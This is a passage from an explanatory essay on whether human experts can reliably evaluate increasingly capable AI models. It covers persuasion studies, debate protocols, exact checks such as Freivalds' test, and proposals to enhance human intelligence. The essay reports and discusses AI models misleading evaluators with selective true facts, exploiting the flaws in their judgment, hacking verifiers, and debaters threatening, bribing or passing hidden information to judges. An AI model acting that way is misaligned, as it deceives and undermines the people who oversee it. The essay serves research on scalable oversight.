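| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |

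In the first two experiments, the model was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Truth had a consistent advantage only when the model itself favored it. Telling GPT-4o to use accurate arguments greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, partly because it then refused to do so in about 15% of conversations. Even without being told to be truthful, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote them. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

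Some results were more favorable to the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. Hearing the other side also helped, as it did in the debate experiments. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

Models could also mislead people without lying much. In the first two experiments, belief in the theory rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can pick true but suggestive facts and leave out what would explain them, like the adviser in the mining-ship example who didn't mention the dust. An evaluator who checks each statement separately will find nothing wrong, so she needs to know enough about the subject to notice what is missing.

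### Attention and settled opinions

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks AI persuasion will have less effect in practice than in such experiments. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it is hard to get people's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold. Researchers get participants' attention by paying them to have the conversation.

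A follow-up to the persuasion contest supports Simon's caution. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The evidence on existing views is less favorable to him. Of the participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. But many of them may not have held their original opinion very firmly.

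Evaluators can't rely on either limit, because their job is to pay attention to the model, and a developer may record their verdict within minutes, long before the effect wears off. A settled belief could protect them if it is correct. For example, a pharmacist who has known for years that two drugs are dangerous together has a reason to reject a clever argument for combining them.

### Who is harder to persuade

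In the quiz, some participants resisted every attempt to steer them toward a wrong answer, and others gave in every time. Chance explains part of this variation because each person faced only about five such attempts. If everyone had been equally easy to mislead, the rates at which they gave in would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 32 points, which suggests that some people were easier to mislead than others. But participants' confidence in an answer did not predict whether it was the one the persuader promoted.

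Costello and colleagues looked for the characteristics of people who are easy to persuade. For each type of person, they estimated a swing: the expected rise in belief when the model argued for a theory plus the expected fall when it argued against it. The swing was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter.

Education made little difference. More educated participants had a swing 1.6 points smaller, with a p-value of 0.042, which is weak evidence when researchers examine many characteristics at once. Frequent AI users also had a smaller swing, by 4.2 points, and people who trusted AI had a larger one, by 5.4. Age, race, religiosity and political views had no reliable link with the size of the swing.

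The swing measures resistance to the truth as well as to falsehood, so a small one doesn't necessarily show good judgment. Researchers would need to report shifts toward the truth and shifts toward falsehood separately for people with more and less education.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models outdid human persuaders by 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge of the issue, and by 5.4 points among those at the 75th. This is the only result in these experiments that directly concerns knowledge of the subject, and it does not show whether knowledgeable people resisted the models better or responded more to the human persuaders. Prior agreement with the position also affected the models' lead, but none of the other 12 characteristics tested had a significant effect.

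None of these results measures reasoning ability directly. Recchia and colleagues came closer by measuring numeracy, which correlated weakly with accuracy, but older research on persuasion by people covers intelligence more thoroughly.

### Understanding an argument and accepting it

In 1968, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that intelligence has two opposing effects on persuasion. An argument can change someone's mind only if she takes it in, which requires attention and understanding, and then accepts it. In simplified form,

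chance of persuasion = chance of taking in the argument × chance of accepting it once taken in

More intelligent people are more likely to understand a complicated argument, so it is more able to persuade them. But they are also more likely to find its flaws or think of objections. Whether intelligence makes someone easier or harder to persuade depends on which effect is larger, and this varies with the argument.

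| Wrong argument | Lower reasoning ability | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, with a visible flaw | 90% × 60% = 54% | 95% × 40% = 38% | 100% × 20% = 20% |
| Complicated, with a visible flaw | 20% × 60% = 12% | 60% × 40% = 24% | 90% × 20% = 18% |
| Complicated, with a hidden flaw | 20% × 60% = 12% | 60% × 55% = 33% | 90% × 50% = 45% |

A simple argument most often persuades the least able person. A complicated argument with a visible flaw most often persuades a person of middling ability, because they understand most of it but miss the flaw more often than the most able person does. If the flaw is so well hidden that hardly anyone can find it, the most able person is the easiest to persuade. This could happen with the obfuscated arguments described earlier, where a long proof contains an error that nobody can locate.

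*Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992) combined the results of earlier experiments to test these ideas. On average, more intelligent people were harder to influence, which resembles the first row of the invented example. McGuire's model fitted better for self-esteem, since people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence.

This is the best evidence that intelligence protects people, but it may not apply to capable models. The experiments used messages written by people, many of which were probably simple enough for most participants to follow. Current models can produce much longer and more technical arguments.

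They can also keep explaining until the listener understands. Suppose everyone takes in the whole argument. If the flaw were visible, the three people would accept the argument 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, so intelligence would help a lot. If the flaw were hidden, they would accept it 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, so intelligence would hardly help. The benefit of extra reasoning ability then depends on whether it is enough to find the flaw.

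McGuire's model also leaves out deference. In the model, an argument can't persuade someone who doesn't understand it, but a chatbot's user may accept a conclusion just because the answer sounds expert or contains many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. People with lower reasoning ability could therefore be more vulnerable to a complicated argument than the table suggests.

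### Numeracy and political loyalty

People can also use their reasoning ability to defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues studied this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they first circulated in 2013. They gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed.

One version of the table showed results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. In this table the cream is associated with worse results, because 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number. In other versions, the researchers relabeled the same kind of numbers as the effect of a handgun ban on crime, and they varied whether the right answer favored the ban.

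More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun ban problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among the most numerate participants. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, accepting a quick impression if it supports their side and doing the arithmetic if it doesn't.

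Later studies have had mixed results. Nurse and Grant (2020) found a similar pattern in Australia with data about climate change. Lind and colleagues (2022) asked Swedish adults about refugees and crime, and people's views again affected their answers, but less so among the more numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large and more representative American sample. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that better reasoners are generally more biased, though some may be on some issues.

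The skin cream version shows more clearly how general reasoning ability can help an evaluator. The table contained everything needed for the right answer, so a person who could compare two proportions needed no knowledge of skin. The handgun version shows that even a person who can do the calculation may not bother if her first impression suits her. An evaluator who already trusts a model could stop checking for the same reason.

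### The pharmacist and the logician

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dose of a drug that is ten times too high. A pharmacist can notice the error even if the dose is the same throughout the answer, but a logician with no medical training can tell that something is wrong only if the answer contradicts itself, such as by giving two different doses.

Training may make that kind of mistake rarer, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. The logician would then have fewer mistakes to catch. The pharmacist could still check the dose against what she knows, unless the model no longer made errors she would recognize.

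Knowledge may also have a drawback that McGuire's model would predict. A pharmacist can follow a technical argument about how the body breaks down a drug, whereas the logician may ignore it. If the argument has a hidden flaw, it could lead the pharmacist to give up a correct belief, much as CORA's cited sources seemed to do with some of the dermatologists.

Researchers could separate the effects of knowledge and general intelligence by having pharmacists and tax lawyers with equal reasoning scores talk to a model that argues for right and wrong answers about both drugs and taxes. If intelligence provides most of the protection, each group should resist wrong answers about equally well in both subjects. If knowledge does, each group should resist them better in its own subject.

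The persuasion experiments did not include such a comparison. Their clearest lesson for evaluators is that laypeople were poor at noticing false claims and that education helped very little. Rhodes and Wood's results still give some reason to expect intelligent people to be harder to influence. The case for domain knowledge rests more on the kinds of error it can expose than on direct measurements of resistance to AI persuasion.

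All of this evidence comes from people within the normal range of human ability, and trends within that range may not continue beyond it. A researcher who tested the complicated argument with a visible flaw on only the two less able people would conclude that reasoning ability makes people easier to persuade, but the third person's response would contradict this. Even if persuadability fell steadily with ability among ordinary people, that would not tell us how someone with enhanced intelligence would fare against a model that had also improved.

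## The argument that every expert advantage is temporary

Someone with enhanced intelligence might hold out against a stronger model for longer than today's experts, but perhaps not forever. The argument that every human evaluator eventually loses has five premises:

1. A human evaluator's knowledge, reasoning and time are bounded.
2. Models' capability in her field keeps rising.
3. Developers optimize models, directly or indirectly, for evaluators' approval.
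4. For every human evaluator, there are wrong outputs that she would accept, and a capable enough model can find them.
5. No other safeguard grows with the model.

If all five premises hold, experts will eventually accept models' wrong answers about as often as laypeople do. The premises must all hold for the same task, so experts keep their advantage on any task where one premise fails. The conclusion also has no date, so it is consistent with an advantage that lasts two years or 50.

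Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the core of this argument with an evolutionary comparison. People's ability to recognize good arguments evolved among other people, so he expects it to withstand roughly human levels of persuasion. He imagines an AI system whose sentences are scored from 1 to 100 for how valuable they seem to a reader. The system is useful only if its sentences score higher than a person's would, so it must search harder for high scores than a person does. A strong enough search will find sentences that score well because of flaws in the reader.

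The comparison leaves out the methods people have since developed to aid their judgment. Bookkeepers who reconcile two accounts and statisticians who insist on a control group are using methods that no one trying to persuade our ancestors had to overcome. Most of the objections concern whether such methods can keep up with models.

### Evaluators can improve too

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) compares judging AI debates to forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professional forecasters. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, and their success came from methods that improved with practice. Brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters one or two years later. Irving and Askell hope researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" in a similar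 way.

They add that knowing a subject and judging an argument may be different skills. Skill at weighing arguments might carry over to other fields even though expertise often doesn't. If so, a developer who selects evaluators only by professional qualifications could miss some of the best ones.

Training raises an evaluator's limits without removing them, and the number of evaluators is limited too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that the supply of AI labor grows like an industrial product, while oversight depends on people. If experts check all of a company's AI output today and that output doubles every year, the same number of experts would be checking about 3% of it after five years. The paper also predicts that human skill will decline, partly because junior staff lose the work they used to learn from. If so, evaluators would become less capable while models improved.

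### Tasks that leave no room for improvement

As in the counting game, a model that has mastered a task can't get better at it by becoming more capable, so an expert who can match the model at that task keeps her advantage over laypeople.

But developers go beyond mastered tasks. Once a model reliably looks up safe doses, they will want it to plan treatments. Irving and Askell expect advanced systems to take on more consequential work that requires more reasoning. Their examples include designing the best transit system, which may take more computation than a person can manage, and deciding whether an injury was due to malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions might involve more fields than any one person can study. Mastery can therefore preserve experts' advantage on particular tasks, but probably not across a whole profession.

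### Rewarding results instead of approval

If developers train a model only on checked results, such as whether its program passes tests or its forecast comes true, it gets less practice at persuading people. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, models rewarded for actually being correct misled people much less.

However, an automatic check is a crude evaluator. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) observes that a verifier treats an answer the model got by hacking another company's answer key the same as one it worked out honestly. A right answer also doesn't show that the model avoided harmful side effects while reaching it.

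Many results also arrive too late to serve as rewards. A hospital may need five years to learn whether a treatment plan was good. Even if a company trains only on results, it still decides which model to sell, and customers decide which one to keep using. If both prefer persuasive models, their approval still shapes the models indirectly.

Developers could at least keep their best experts out of training and have them examine only finished models. If the experts reject one, the developer trains another by a different method. The developer is still searching for a model that passes, but makes perhaps ten attempts instead of millions, so the experts should stay reliable for longer. The benefit shrinks if the developer trains the next model on the experts' objections.

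### Checks that no argument can influence

The claim that every evaluator has blind spots a model can find is false for some kinds of output. Suppose a model says it has multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers) called A and B, each with a thousand rows and columns, and presents the result as C. Repeating the work by the usual method takes about a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test, a standard shortcut, takes about three million. The evaluator fills a column r with random zeros and ones, then compares

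A × (B × r) with C × r

The two sides always agree if C is right, and disagree at least half the time if C contains even one wrong number. The model has to present C before the evaluator picks the random numbers, so it can't choose an error to fit them. After 20 rounds, a wrong result has less than one chance in a million of passing, no matter how intelligent the model is.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends this kind of guarantee to human evaluators, who make mistakes. The guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and can use any strategy. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim and the evaluator has a known error rate, the chance that she ever accepts a false claim stays below a limit she chose in advance. More checks lower that chance, but each one also gives her another opportunity to reject a true claim by mistake.

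The table shows this trade-off for Freivalds' test, assuming that the evaluator carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, every mistake produces the wrong verdict, and one failed check leads to rejection.

| Number of checks | Wrong result survives | Right result survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

Expertise helps here by reducing slips. If an expert carries out 99.5% of checks correctly, a right result passes 20 of them 90% of the time instead of 67%. A more capable model can't remove this advantage, because it doesn't affect the random numbers or the expert's arithmetic.

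Most claims have no test this efficient. The same paper describes an organizer who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random, such as a speaker having a room. If one of 100 requirements fails, a single check finds it 1% of the time, and the organizer has to check 50 different requirements for an even chance of finding it. Freivalds' test works so well because one wrong number anywhere makes at least half of all possible checks fail. A long argument that a drug is safe is more like the schedule, but nobody has a complete list of what to check.

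Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs exactly, but only proofs of formal statements, and a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it is meant to express. To prove a treatment safe, someone would have to define "safe" formally, and an expert would have to judge the definition. The expert could then concentrate on a page of definitions instead of a thousand pages of proof, but a model that wrote the definitions could still mislead her about them.

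Methods that are only partly formal can help with less mathematical material. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model extracts simple facts from the record of what an AI agent did, and a logic program combines them into a verdict. The researchers used models of four sizes from one family as both judges and agents. The method's lead over ordinary model judges grew with the size of the agent, and a judge with 7 billion parameters did well even when evaluating agents with 72 billion. But a fallible model still has to extract the facts, and an agent trained against this judge would probably learn to exploit that step.

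### Whether checking is easier than producing

Some researchers are optimistic for the more general reason that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 times 97 works.

However, an evaluator who saves a great deal of effort by checking work instead of producing it can still be easy to fool, because an easy check is not necessarily an exact one. Reading an essay is easier than writing it, but readers still believe false essays. The multiplication is a safe check because no wrong pair of numbers can pass, however cleverly a model chooses it.

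This matters to developers who want AI models to propose ways of making AI safe. Rejecting a good proposal by mistake does little harm, since a model can write more, but accepting a bad one could be disastrous. Developers therefore need evaluators with a false positive rate close to zero, which isn't guaranteed just because checking a proposal takes less work than writing one.

Evaluators can lower the rate by rejecting answers they are unsure about. Irving and Askell believe that inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, because people facing a possibly catastrophic decision can wait and gather more information. They contrast this with a driver whose brakes have failed, who has to steer one way or the other. But waiting helps only if the evaluator notices her doubt. A model trained against an expert who rejects all doubtful answers will tend to produce wrong answers that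 she feels sure are right.

### Safeguards that improve with the model

Experts can judge a model with help from an opposing AI adviser, which can become more capable at the same pace. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Theoretical results go further. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reviews protocols in which a weak verifier can judge a computation far beyond what it could perform itself by inspecting only a small part of it.

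The second model may not need to be stronger than the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model can detect another's errors. On MMLU, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. Stronger checkers did better on TriviaQA, whose open-ended questions required knowledge that the model being checked lacked.

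Shared blind spots weaken these safeguards, as they do panels of experts. Suppose an AI checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and an expert accepts 20%. If their errors are unrelated, only 2% of wrong answers get past both. If the expert misses everything the checker misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the checker alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that when AI systems check one another, oversight can appear stable even as shared errors make it less reliable.

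*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the helper systems used to train or check a model are probably exploitable too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the extra round made up for a weaker judge but didn't stop the decline. The solver used it for bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The weakened judge's reliability started lower and fell about as fast as the standard judge's had with one round fewer.

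A debate can do harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater often has several winning arguments to choose from. It could choose the one that also hints at something the judge was never asked to consider, and the information it conveys this way can add up over many rounds.

So the premise that no other safeguard grows with the model is false as stated. Whether these safeguards grow fast enough is much less certain, and they may reduce the need for human experts more than they preserve the experts' advantage.

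### A judge who is good enough

Irving and Askell describe a possibility in which some judges stay reliable however strong the debaters become. They think of debate as an amplifier. Better debaters would help a strong judge, because she can follow reasoning she couldn't have produced, check a fact once someone tells her where to look, and correct a bias once someone points it out. But better debaters would mislead a weak judge more, because she rewards arguments that appeal to her biases. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

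Majority voting, which they also discuss, has a threshold of this kind. If 101 judges are each right 55% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16%. Adding voters makes the majority more accurate when each member is slightly better than chance and less accurate when each is slightly worse. On the threshold view, making debaters more skilled has a similar effect.

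In the Elo model, an evaluator's chances depend on the gap between her ability and the AI's, so she has to keep improving as AI does. A judge above the threshold would not have to keep improving, so training that lifted a layperson over it would be far more valuable than training that let her keep up for two more years.

Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition. Debate could be unreliable across a wide range of judge ability, the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it, and it is unclear whether people are above it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers debaters who find a "bug" in the human judge or try to bribe or threaten her. They wouldn't need to be able to keep their promises or carry out their threats, as long as she believed them.

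Researchers could look for a threshold by pairing judges of varying ability with debaters of varying ability. The invented figures below show how often judges might be right under each view.

| View and judge | Weak debaters | Stronger debaters | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap matters: layperson | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Only the gap matters: expert | 80% | 65% | 56% |
| Threshold lies between them: layperson | 60% | 45% | 25% |
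| Threshold lies between them: expert | 75% | 85% | 95% |

To show a threshold, researchers would need to find that accuracy rises for one group and falls for the other as the same debaters improve. A high score for experts would not be enough, since they also start at 80% if only the gap matters.

Such a test is easy to get wrong. Irving and Askell stress that the debaters must be skilled, because an unpracticed liar may lose where a practiced one would win. Researchers need to know the right answer, the wrong answer has to be plausible, and the liar must not give the lie away by hesitating. The result should also hold in new subjects, because developers eventually want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows.

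The same person might also be above the threshold in one debate format and below it in another. In an informal trial, two people argued about whether a hidden image showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won by pinning the liar down to smaller and smaller parts of the image. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next trial.

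Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy only for judges above a certain capability, which fits the threshold view, but their judges were models. No experiment can include debaters of unlimited ability, so a curve that rises throughout the tested range could still fall later. A mathematical proof can cover debaters stronger than any that exist. The protocols that Holland and colleagues review have such proofs, but only for questions that fit the proofs' assumptions.

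### The case for enhancing human intelligence

In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They want to shut down frontier AI development, and they think enhancing human intelligence is the most promising of several ways to use the time gained.

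*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that AI models can't solve alignment for us. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. A model smart enough to solve it would be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody today could check whether its proposal was safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to the alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold. They argue that humans "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. These enhanced humans would also share ordinary human motives, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a great advantage over AI. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest methods ranging from embryo selection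 to gene editing in adults, and concede that success isn't guaranteed.

This plan seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's argument that a system trained on human evaluators' approval will find and exploit the flaws in their judgment instead of learning to do good work. Enhanced people would still have flaws, so a strong enough system should be able to exploit those too.

The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve the alignment problem themselves, over years or decades in which nobody builds stronger models, rather than evaluate ever stronger models. They accept that human judgment is limited, and they would stop the rise in capability and the training for approval that make this limit so dangerous. The alchemists had to resist only their own wishful thinking, since nobody was generating millions of recipes to find the most convincing one. Enhanced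 people may be intelligent enough to avoid that kind of self-deception, even if a machine that searches for ways to fool them could still succeed.

Critics of Yudkowsky's view of evaluators say that it treats judgment as useless until it is nearly perfect. In the reward model experiments, better evaluators withstood more optimization, and developers may not need much optimization. Thousands of copies of a model that did safety research as well as a good human researcher would be extremely useful, and training that model might not require enough optimization to make its evaluators' judgment unreliable. A counterargument is that a model that does good human-level work may be harder to train than one that earns high ratings by misleading people.

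The enhancement plan also has critics, who argue that smarter people might speed up the development of dangerous AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a defense of human intelligence amplification, replies with a reversal test, which it admits isn't a proof. Making people less intelligent would probably not reduce the risk, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making them more intelligent probably would reduce it. But the test doesn't account for who becomes more intelligent first. If AI developers did, the risk could rise before it fell.

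Other critics doubt that enhanced people would be trustworthy. Someone who distrusts superhuman machines might also distrust people far more intelligent than anyone alive, who would still want status and power. Yudkowsky and Soares take the danger of a power grab seriously and recommend small, gradual enhancements for visibly altruistic people, within well-designed institutions.

Time is also a problem. A commenter in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* thinks AI timelines are too short to raise a generation of enhanced children, and so prefers enhancing adults. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't compete with AI development and say the AI race has to stop first.

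### How long a 200-point lead lasts

A simple calculation shows why stopping the race matters. Suppose a model starts with an Elo rating of 1100 and gains 100 points a year. The table shows what share of its wrong answers the earlier layperson (rated 1000), the earlier expert (1200) and an enhanced expert (1400) would each catch.

| Year | Model's rating | Layperson | Expert | Enhanced expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
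| 0 | 1100 | 36% | 64% | 85% |
| 2 | 1300 | 15% | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 1500 | 5% | 15% | 36% |
| 6 | 1700 | 2% | 5% | 15% |

After two years, the expert catches only as many errors as the layperson did at the start. In this sense, her 200-point edge lasts two years, and the enhancement buys two more. In general,

years gained = lead / (model's yearly gain − evaluator's yearly gain)

If the model gained 50 points a year instead of 100, it would take four years to close the same lead. It would also take four years if the model gained 100 points a year and the evaluator gained 50 through better training or tools. But if the enhanced expert first has to grow up, and the model gains 100 points a year for those 20 years, its rating will be 3100 when she starts work, and her extra 200 points will make no practical difference.

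These ratings and rates are invented. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much better a person one step beyond Einstein would be at catching a model's errors, and their phrase "one or two steps" has no unit. Researchers could start by measuring how many rating points a given difference in reasoning ability corresponds to among ordinary people who judge the same models, though the result might not carry over to enhanced people.

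A temporary lead can be enough for a single decision. A mathematician refereeing a proof only needs to judge that proof correctly, even if next year's model could fool her. The lead can also be enough if people use it to build something more durable, such as an exact test that will still work when their own judgment no longer does. Similarly, some supporters of debate accept that human judges will eventually fail, but hope the judges will last long enough to help find a better method of alignment.

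An evaluator's reliability matters as much as how long her advantage lasts. Even at the start, the expert in the table misses 36% of the wrong answers, which is far too many if one mistake would be fatal. *HIA and X-risk part 1* describes building artificial general intelligence as this kind of problem, in which nobody would be left to try again if the first attempt failed.

A temporary lead is also not enough for continuing supervision. Pharmacists who check a chatbot's advice for a hospital need to keep catching errors after every update, and the developer may have trained each update on their past corrections. Some decisions that look final can also be reopened. Experts may be right to reject a plan to give an AI system more authority, but a stronger model can argue for the plan again two years later. If they accept it then, they may not be able to take the authority back.
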